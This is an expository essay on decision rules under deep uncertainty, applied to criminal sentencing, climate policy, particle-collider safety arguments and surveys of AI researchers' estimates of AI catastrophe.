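In a risk decision, each state is a possible value of the unknown risk, and w is the average result at that risk. The rules therefore average over aleatory uncertainty and take the worst case only over epistemic uncertainty. If the states were "accident" and "no accident" instead, maximin would reject every activity that might cause an accident whose harm exceeded the activity's benefit, however unlikely the accident.

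### Accepting or rejecting one activity

Suppose an activity brings a benefit B and causes a loss L with probability p. Its expected payoff is B − pL, and rejecting it has a payoff of zero. The break-even risk is p* = B/L, so the expected payoff from accepting equals L(p* − p). The decision-maker knows only that p is between p_lo and p_hi, and p* also lies in that range.

The worst payoff from accepting is L(p* − p_hi), and the payoff from rejecting is always zero. Maximin therefore permits accepting only if p_hi is at most p*.

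Under minimax regret, someone who accepts has most to regret if the risk is p_hi, when she has lost L(p_hi − p*) compared with rejecting. Someone who rejects has most to regret if the risk is p_lo, when she has given up L(p* − p_lo). The rule accepts if the first regret is no larger than the second:

p_hi − p* ≤ p* − p_lo, or (p_lo + p_hi) / 2 ≤ p*

The minimax-regret rule compares the midpoint of the range with the break-even risk. Expected utility uses the mean instead, if there is one.

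Suppose the risk ranges from 0.01% to 10% and the break-even risk is 1%, with B = 1 and L = 100. Maximin rejects because 10% is above 1%. Minimax regret also rejects because the midpoint of the range, 5.005%, is above 1%. The greatest regret is 9 from accepting and 0.99 from rejecting.

Minimax regret and maximin differ less than their definitions suggest. When a range covers several orders of magnitude, its midpoint is almost exactly half its upper end, so minimax regret works like maximin with the limit doubled, and p_lo hardly matters. With an upper end of 10%, lowering p_lo from 0.01% to one in a billion would change the midpoint only from 5.005% to 5.000%.

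Under expected utility, the decision depends on how the decision-maker spreads her credence over the range. If she puts it all on the two ends, she should accept when she gives the upper end less than 9.9%. If she spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 1.4% and she should reject.

### Adopting part of an activity

Some activities can be adopted in part. A health service can give a new treatment to some patients, and a utility can build three plants instead of thirty. If a fraction z of the activity brings a fraction z of both the benefit and the expected loss, the greatest regret is zL(p_hi − p*) if the risk is high and (1 − z)L(p* − p_lo) if it is low. Increasing z raises the first and lowers the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

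z = (p* − p_lo) / (p_hi − p_lo)

In the example, z is 0.99/9.99, or about 10%. This is also the credence in the upper end at which an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent. In the table, p_lo stays at 0.01% and p* at 1%.

| Upper end of the range | Maximin | Minimax regret, all or nothing | Minimax regret, partial adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Accept | Accept | 100% |
| 1.5% | Reject | Accept | 66% |
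| 5% | Reject | Reject | 20% |
| 10% | Reject | Reject | 10% |

In the last row, partial adoption lowers the greatest regret only from 0.99 to 0.89. The reduction is much larger when the case for each option is about equally strong, as in Manski's example of sentencing young male offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of the offenders, and 23% of those confined did not reoffend within two years. Of the 89% who were not confined, 41% did not reoffend in that time. Nobody knows how those left free would have behaved after confinement, or how those confined would have behaved without it. If judges had confined everyone, the share who did not reoffend could therefore have been anywhere from 2.5% to 91.5%. If they had confined nobody, it would have been between 36.5% and 47.5%.

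Maximin selects no confinement, because its worst case of 36.5% is better than the 2.5% for confinement. Minimax regret selects confinement, because the midpoint of its range is 47%, compared with 42% for no confinement. If a state may treat similar offenders differently, the minimax-regret choice is to confine 55% of them, which reduces the maximum regret from 45 percentage points under confinement for all to 25.

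Confinement is the minimax-regret choice when the decision is all-or-nothing, mainly because judges had seldom used it. Its range therefore covers nearly everything from 0% to 100%, which puts the midpoint close to 50%. Minimax regret can favour a little-known option over a familiar one with a poor record, so it is not inherently cautious.

*Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) reports that minimax regret always divides a population between two policies when it is unclear which is better, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to unequal treatment. A planner who divides the population can also learn from the results and change the shares later. The simplest version of the problem assumes that one person's treatment does not affect what happens to others (Manski, 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*).

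This condition fails when a small trial can cause the whole loss. For example, one release of an engineered organism that spreads by itself may be as dangerous as a hundred. A fraction z of the activity then brings a benefit of only zB but carries the full expected loss of pL. If the risk is 10%, a trial at one-tenth scale has a payoff of 0.1 − 10 = −9.9, which is worse than the −9 from full adoption. The trial's greatest regret is 9.9, compared with 0.99 for rejecting the activity. The expected loss acts as one of Manski's large fixed costs, since the decision-maker incurs all of it at any scale.

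The possibility of a serious accident does not by itself rule out partial adoption. Three reactors have about a tenth as many expected accidents as thirty, even if every accident would be equally bad. Before approving a trial on minimax-regret grounds, a regulator needs evidence that the expected loss shrinks with the size of the trial.

### Sets of distributions and degrees of aversion

A decision-maker often knows more than a range but less than a full distribution. She may be sure, for instance, that the upper end deserves between 2% and 12% of her credence. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, proposed a rule for such cases. The decision-maker calculates the expected utility of each option under every distribution in her set, and judges the option by the lowest result:

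value of an option = min over P in C of (expected utility under P)

where C is the set of distributions. For the accept-or-reject decision, this means comparing the highest mean in the set with the break-even risk. If the rest of her credence is on the lower end, a 2% credence in the upper end gives a mean of 0.21% and a 12% credence gives 1.21%. She rejects the activity because 1.21% is above 1%. If her highest credence were 8%, the highest mean would be 0.81% and she would accept, although the risk might still be 10%. Maxmin expected utility coincides with maximin only if she allows every distribution over the range. Conservative Bayesian inference finds its worst-case mean in the same way.

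Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage had done for expected utility. Under the usual independence condition, someone who prefers option f to option g must still prefer f after mixing both with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's result is certain. They add uncertainty aversion, under which someone indifferent between two options considers a mixture of them at least as good as either. This allows for hedging, since a mixture of two projects that do badly under opposite theories does tolerably under both. Preferences that meet these and some more ordinary conditions are exactly those of someone who uses maxmin expected utility with some set C. These preferences include the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described.

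Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a less extreme rule. The decision-maker has a set of possible probability distributions π and a second distribution μ that says how credible each of them is. She calculates the expected utility of an option under each π, applies an increasing function φ to it, and averages the results:

value of an option = average over μ of φ(expected utility under π)

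If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave (bending downwards), low expected utilities count for more than high ones and the decision-maker is ambiguity-averse. One form they derive is φ(x) = −exp(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion. In the example, accepting has an expected utility of −9 if the risk is 10% and 0.99 if it is 0.01%. The table shows the highest credence in the 10% risk at which a decision-maker would still accept.

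| Ambiguity aversion α | Highest credence in the 10% risk at which she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | 9.9% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.44% |
| 1 | 0.008% |
| Infinite (worst case) | 0% |

In a working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues objected that maxmin expected utility mixes belief with attitude. If one regulator uses a wider set of distributions than another, she may have less information or may simply be more cautious, and the set alone doesn't show which. The smooth model puts information into μ and caution into φ. (Epstein challenged this separation in 2010 with thought experiments in Ellsberg's style, which *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a published reply, argues are no problem for the model.)

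The separation would help an agency that wanted to publish its degree of caution. But the smooth model requires μ, a distribution over the possible risks, so it suits a regulator who has a distribution but does not fully trust it, and is of no use to someone who cannot defend any. The table also shows that the answer changes quickly with α, and regulators have no settled value for α.

### A climate policy chosen by minimax regret

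Minimax regret suits climate policy because researchers have several credible climate models and no agreed way to weight them. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, first applied the rule to uncertainty about the climate model alone. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, by DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), added uncertainty about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs lose weight. A cost a century from now counts for 37% of the same cost today at a rate of 1%, and for 0.09% at 7%.

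The disagreement about the discount rate is partly factual, because it depends on how fast the economy will grow, and partly ethical. Further climate research would not settle the ethical part. The economist Nicholas Stern discounted the welfare of future generations by 0.1% a year and recommended rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used 3% and recommended slower ones.

DeCanio and colleagues used six climate models, of which the most sensitive predicts about 55% more warming per tonne of carbon than the least sensitive. They combined each with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, which gave 42 possible states of the world. They used a simple model of the world economy in which the yearly cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and the damage rises with the square of the warming. For each state, they calculated the path of emission cuts with the lowest total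 discounted cost. Adding a policy of no cuts to these 42 paths gave 43 options. They calculated the regret of every option in every state, which is its total cost minus the cost of the best path for that state.

The table shows the greatest regret for each of four options under the middle assumptions about costs and damage. The unit appears to be percentage points of the discounted value of future world output.

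| Policy | Greatest regret |
|---|---|
| Best path for a 2% rate and the second most sensitive model | 0.273 |
| Best path for a 1% rate and the most sensitive model | 0.526 |
| Best path for a 7% rate and the least sensitive model | 13.467 |
| No emission cuts | 44.201 |

Minimax regret chooses the first policy. Its regret reaches about 0.27 both when it cuts too little (the right rate is 1% and the most sensitive model is correct) and when it cuts too much (the right rate is 4% and the least sensitive model is correct). The rule balances these two mistakes, as it does in the formula for partial adoption.

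DeCanio and colleagues present the result as a way to handle deep uncertainty without the "extreme conservatism" of worst-case rules, and their figures support this. Every policy costs most when the discount rate is 1% and the most sensitive model is correct, so maximin would choose the best path for that state. That path's greatest regret is almost twice that of the minimax-regret path.

The study repeated the calculation for nine combinations of abatement cost and climate damage. In every case, the chosen policy was based on a 2% rate and one of the three most sensitive models. Even if the most sensitive model is correct, the chosen policy keeps peak warming below 2°C in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, which both assume the highest abatement cost, warming peaks at 2.2°C and 2.7°C. With no emission cuts, warming would eventually reach 14.7°C under one of the models and the middle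 assumptions.

These temperatures depend on a very simple model. The planner commits to a path at the start and never revises it, and the best paths eventually remove more carbon from the air than the world emits, on a scale that nobody has shown to be feasible. DeCanio and colleagues acknowledge that the minimax-regret calculation leaves out uncertainty about future emissions without climate policy and about the shapes of the cost and damage functions.

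### How the range and the list of options affect the choice

The 2% rate results largely from starting the range at 1%. With a 1% rate and the fourth model in order of sensitivity, doing nothing costs 42% of discounted future output and the best path costs 3.5%. With a 5% rate, the figures are 0.79% and 0.51%. Regrets are therefore far larger in the states with a 1% rate. If we remove those states and the policies designed for them from the published table of regrets, the winner is a policy for a 3% rate, with a maximum regret of 0.133. A policy for a 2% rate and a less sensitive model comes close, at 0.152. The choice of 1% was partly technical, because the calculation has no solution at zero, a rate some economists have defended.

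Manski accepts that the set of possible states is ultimately subjective, but argues that data should do much to limit it. His 2026 paper gives an example with three doctors, whose records put a treatment's survival rate between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all their patients, it must be between 50% and 60%. This narrower range depends on the assumption of a shared rate, and Manski holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Using data to limit the possible states is a good approach when there are cases to count. For a disaster that has never happened, data may rule out very high risks but seldom show whether the upper end should be 1% or 10%.

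A stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the activity in the accept-or-reject example is one plant, and someone adds a proposal for ten plants, with ten times the benefit and expected loss.

| Option | Payoff if the risk is 0.01% | Payoff if the risk is 10% | Greatest regret with two options | Greatest regret with three options |
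|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plant | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| One plant | 0.99 | −9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ten plants | 9.9 | −90 | | 90 |

When the only options are building nothing and building one plant, minimax regret favors building nothing. Adding a ten-plant proposal changes the choice to one plant, because it raises the regret of building nothing from 0.99 to 9.9. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice between the others. A developer could exploit this by submitting an oversized plan alongside the one she wants. Under maximin and expected utility, the ten-plant proposal cannot change which of the other two options ranks higher.

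Partial adoption has the same problem. The formula gives a tenth of a plant if at most one could be built, and about one plant if at most ten could be built.

A partial defence is that a new option cannot change the regret of the others if the list already includes the best possible response to every state, because it cannot beat any of those responses. The climate study meets this requirement for emission cuts, because it includes the best path for each of its 42 states. A new technology, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, could still change the regrets. A regulator would therefore have to define what is feasible before she sees the proposals, which is difficult when developers know more about this than she does.

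Extreme scenarios affect both maximin and minimax regret. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 20% instead of 10%. The greatest regret from accepting rises from 9 to 19, and the recommended share under partial adoption falls from 10% to 5%, however little anyone believes the expert. If a decision-maker gave the new figure a credence of 1 in 10,000, her mean estimate would rise by at most 0.002 percentage points.

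The natural remedy is to leave out far-fetched scenarios, but that requires a judgement about probability. If the decision-maker sets p_hi at her 95th percentile for the risk, maximin amounts to comparing that percentile with the break-even risk, and minimax regret to comparing it with roughly twice the break-even risk. Like the percentile itself, both rules then leave out the worst 5% of cases.

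Manski replies to such criticism that no decision rule is clearly best when no option is at least as good as another in every state. That is a fair reply for someone who has only a range, but few people who have studied a risk think that 10% is exactly as defensible as 0.01%. If an analyst can say even that the upper end deserves less than 8% of her credence, with the rest near the lower end, she can use maxmin expected utility, which would reverse the decision to reject in the example.

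## Collider disasters and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Cosmic rays have caused collisions similar to those in particle colliders throughout the universe for billions of years, so physicists have more evidence about collider disasters than analysts have about most disasters that have never happened. Physicists have used this evidence to put very low upper bounds on the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth. But the chance of a mistake in their argument may be much larger than these bounds.

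### Strangelets, black holes and cosmic rays

The dispute began in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek was trying to calm fears about black holes when he brought up strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract an atomic nucleus, absorb it, and capture electrons until it was negative again. It might repeat this until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports a surge of media inquiries.

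Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that a strangelet disaster required four unlikely things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to come to rest, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make a strangelet. They also considered vacuum decay, in which a collision tips empty space into a lower-energy state and the destruction spreads at the speed of light. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^47 comparable collisions whose effects would have reached us by now, and RHIC was expected to cause 2 × 10^11. That puts the risk of vacuum decay below about 2 in 10^36.

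Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. Cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon about 10^28 times without destroying the Moon, but a strangelet made there would probably be moving fast enough to break up. A strangelet made when two beams collide head-on could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of supernovae limits how often such strangelets can be produced.

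The table gives the bounds for ten years of RHIC. The last column multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumption | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, if iron collisions at lower energies can make strangelets | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, if only nuclei as heavy as gold at RHIC's energy can | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
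| Moon, if a nucleus as heavy as gold is needed, but lower energies are enough | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, if iron is enough, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, if both gold and RHIC's energy are needed | No limit | No limit |

Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest bound very seriously, because theory suggests that lower energies are better for making strangelets. They also pointed out that the supernova bound fails if strangelets survive long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before a star can form. They conceded that no purely empirical limit is satisfactory on worst-case assumptions, and they relied mainly on the theoretical arguments.

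### How much confidence the bounds deserve

The Brookhaven review claims "a very high level of confidence" and Dar and colleagues claim safety "beyond reasonable doubt", but neither gives a number. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, worked out what the Moon bounds imply in a 2015 note to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003). The bounds are set at the risk for which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that risk, the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is little evidence against a risk that high. By the zero-failure formula used in reliability testing, the bounds have only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, they would all have to be three times higher, even if every physical assumption were right.

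Dar and colleagues also wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At 20 billion collisions a year and their limit of 1 in 10^19 per collision, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over that time is one. Kent pointed out that their bound is therefore consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during such a run.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reviewed the safety of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and again in 2008. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cosmic rays have already caused collisions equivalent to 100,000 LHC research programmes on the Earth and 10^31 in the visible universe. The report finds "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gives neither a probability of disaster nor a confidence level. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in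 Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the report, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1 in 10^40.

One collider bound does have a stated confidence level. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, because observers can exist only on a planet that has survived. They instead used the Earth's late formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters often sterilised regions of space, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters of this kind happen at most once in a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than a collider to trigger such a disaster, they put the yearly risk from colliders below 1 in 10^12.

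In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent replied that the correction was itself mistaken, because most of the disasters in question can destroy a planet only after it has formed. They would therefore remove early and late planets at the same rate, and the Earth's formation date would give no information about how common they are. He added that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10. A simpler difficulty is that a confidence level of 99.9% leaves a doubt of 1 in 1,000, a billion times larger than the risk it is supposed to exclude.

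### Kent's search for an acceptable risk

Kent's main complaint was that nobody had decided beforehand how small the risk needed to be. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After he objected, its authors removed such judgements and said they were not trying to choose an acceptable limit.

Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion is at least as bad for anyone who is at all averse to risk. Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is a sound way to test whether the bound would be reassuring on its own, which is how Kent used it. It does not give the expected number of deaths, because a bound is not a mean estimate and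 the true risk may be zero.

To find a limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim for a risk below 1 in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, the same expected number of deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year. The supernova bound is 2 in a billion per year, which is two million times higher. If future generations count equally, and people could live on Earth for another billion years, the limit falls to about 1 in 10^22.

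Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year. Kent saw no reason why one danger should justify adding another. He found more merit in the objection that his limit ignores the benefits of research, since a discovery might also have a tiny chance of saving very many lives. But a laboratory that relies on those benefits has to argue that the risk is worth taking, and the laboratories had instead argued that it was negligible.

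Theoretical arguments can bring the mean estimate far below the bound. If a physicist has credence c that dangerous strangelets are possible, and the supernova bound holds if they are, her mean estimate is at most c times the bound. To keep expected deaths over ten years below one, c has to be below 1 in 120, which many physicists would readily accept. To meet the limit of 1 in 10^15 per year, c has to be below 1 in 2 million. Kent warned against combining theoretical arguments with such bounds too freely, because the bounds also depend on theory. If physicists are wrong about whether strangelets can exist, they may also be wrong about how strangelets behave in space.

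### What a possible flaw adds to the mean

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

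In their example, a report calculates a risk of 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of disaster if there is one at 1 in 1,000. The mean risk is therefore 0.999 in a billion plus 1 in a million, or just over 1 in a million. The possibility of a flaw accounts for 99.9% of this and makes the mean about a thousand times the calculated risk.

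The median and the 95th percentile both stay at 1 in a billion, because the reader assigns only a 0.1% probability to the higher risk. A regulator who compared either of them with a safety goal of 1 in 10 million would pass the experiment, while one who used the mean would reject it.

Reactor analysts face a similar problem with accidents that their models leave out. The worst-case bound from reliability engineering has the same form, except that it assumes failure is certain if the claim is wrong. That assumption would be far too pessimistic for colliders, because a mistake in a safety proof does not make the experiment dangerous.

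### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation, and give examples of each. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

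To estimate how often scientific papers are flawed, they cite work by Cokol and colleagues, who found that biomedical journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. The supernova argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

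These rates are only a rough guide. Biomedical papers and hospital prescriptions are very different from theoretical physics, and many errors do not affect a paper's conclusion. But journals retract only a fraction of the papers that are wrong.

The collider literature is more relevant evidence, and it makes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw look optimistic. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection about survival. *The Black Hole Case* says that Kent found "serious conceptual mathematical errors" in both RHIC safety papers, though Ord and colleagues allow that some of the misstated probabilities may have been typesetting mistakes. Kent's own paper gave one of the Brookhaven bounds as twice its real value until he corrected it in 2015. None of these errors gave anyone a positive reason to expect a disaster.

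### The risk if the argument is flawed

The least certain number in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. The table shows the mean, in chances per billion, for a calculated risk of 1 in a billion.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1 in 100 chance of a flaw | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw | 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
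| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 11 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Retraction rates cannot help a reader choose a row. The choice depends on her prior probability of disaster, because that is what she would go back to if she learned that the argument was flawed. It also depends on what she counts as a flaw. Flaws are common but hardly raise the risk if she includes every misprint, and they are rarer but matter more if she includes only errors that would overturn the conclusion. She has to use the same definition when estimating the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw.

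Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw has to be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the probability is that low without a substantive argument.

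For colliders, that seems too demanding. Even without a cosmic-ray calculation, a physicist would have theoretical reasons to doubt every step towards a disaster, so a prior well below 1 in 650 is easy to defend. But the answer depends heavily on the limit. Kent's limit of 1 in 10^15 per year requires the risk if the argument is flawed to be below 1 in 100 billion per year, a level at which nobody's intuition is reliable.

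Independent arguments are a better way to reduce the mean. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster if both are flawed is 1 in 1,000. If the arguments are fully independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, which adds only 1 in a billion to the mean. If a flaw in one makes it 10% likely that the other is flawed too, the increase is 100 in a billion. Arguments that share a theory or a team of authors may well be flawed together.

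The argument that black holes made at the LHC would be safe has several layers of this kind. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, give strong theoretical reasons why a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once, then assume that it would not. Most such black holes would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that became trapped in the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. A black hole could lose its charge, but the process relies on much the same physics as evaporation, so one that was both stable and neutral would be very odd.

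Their last argument assumes that too. Such black holes are possible only if space has extra dimensions, which strengthen gravity at short distances. If this effect ends within about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole could not grow significantly inside the Earth within the solar system's lifetime. If it extends beyond about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the stars.

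Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted more work on the chance that all the layers fail together. Cautious inputs protect against wrong numbers but not against a wrong theory. Ord and colleagues also recommended independent replication and a "red team" that tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later repeated some of the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, using white dwarfs and neutron stars.

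Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even if no safety argument is perfectly reliable. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, they say, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel out. The risks do not cancel out for strangelets, because physicists had described a mechanism. The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper. A reader who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong, and that the report's 1 in a billion should stand, still gets a mean of about 1 in 10 million.

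The possibility of a flaw raises the mean this much only because the calculated risk is so low. If a report put the risk at 10%, a flaw could as easily mean that the true figure was lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that worries about giving weight to tiny probabilities are irrelevant to artificial intelligence, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

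## How far mean and median estimates of AI catastrophe diverge

AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the mean of their estimates can be two or three times the median. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In the results, published in September 2026, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. These figures describe how answers vary between respondents, not how uncertain a single assessor is about the risk.

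### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

Each respondent gives one number. If she follows the rules of probability, that number is already the mean of her own epistemic distribution, and the survey doesn't show how wide that distribution is. Suppose every researcher has 90% credence that the risk is 0.1% and 10% credence that it is 99.1%, and so answers 10%. The mean, median and 95th percentile of the survey answers are then all 10%, even though each researcher's epistemic distribution has a median of 0.1% and a 95th percentile of 99.1%.

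An outsider with no view of her own can use the spread of answers as her epistemic distribution if she thinks that one respondent has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be the one who does. Each answer is then a possible value of the risk, and the mean answer is her probability of catastrophe, just as 9.8% was the probability of an accident at the plant with the possible flaw.

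A real survey meets these conditions only roughly. Respondents are volunteers, so the share who hold a view may be a poor guide to its credibility. Some of the spread may also be noise, if people with the same evidence and similar opinions give different numbers. Surveying ten times as many people would locate the middle of such answers more precisely, but it wouldn't make anyone better informed about AI.

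*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, requesting a probability and a 90% interval around it from each. A questionnaire like this can capture both kinds of spread, because the range of the probabilities measures disagreement between the models and the intervals measure each model's stated uncertainty. However, the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

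### The 2023 and 2024 surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asks how likely progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It randomly assigns each respondent this question or one of two variants. One variant covers only disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the other covers only the next 100 years.

For the latest survey, the group emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

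| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of answers that were 10% or more | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | 51%, all three versions together |
| Share of answers that were 25% or more | | 26%, all three versions together |

The median doubled between the surveys, while the mean rose by about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of respondents change their minds. In the latest survey, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If only 49% had done so, the median would have been below 10% and the mean would have been almost the same. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

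The 75th percentile of the latest answers is about 25%, since 26% of respondents gave at least that much. The mean is between the median and the 75th percentile, so it is raised by high answers from about a quarter of respondents, rather than by a handful who are certain of doom, as it would be in a heavy-tailed distribution.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, with the median in the 40% to 60% band. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey, but much of the gap between the two surveys presumably reflects who chose to attend.

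SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded with current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. But the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few people from such companies, because they now publish less in the venues where it finds participants.

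AI Impacts tries to limit self-selection by writing to every researcher it can reach, paying them, and not mentioning risk in the invitation. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader commenting on Grace (2024) still doubted the results because researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that about 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few people left when they saw the extinction questions. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm about AI, also had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

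That is good evidence about the median but weaker evidence about the mean, which depends on how many people with high estimates reply. Suppose researchers who would answer 10% or more were twice as likely to take part in the latest survey as those who would give lower answers, and that the lower answers average 2.5%. Without this bias, the mean would have been about 13% instead of 18%, and the median would have been below 10%.

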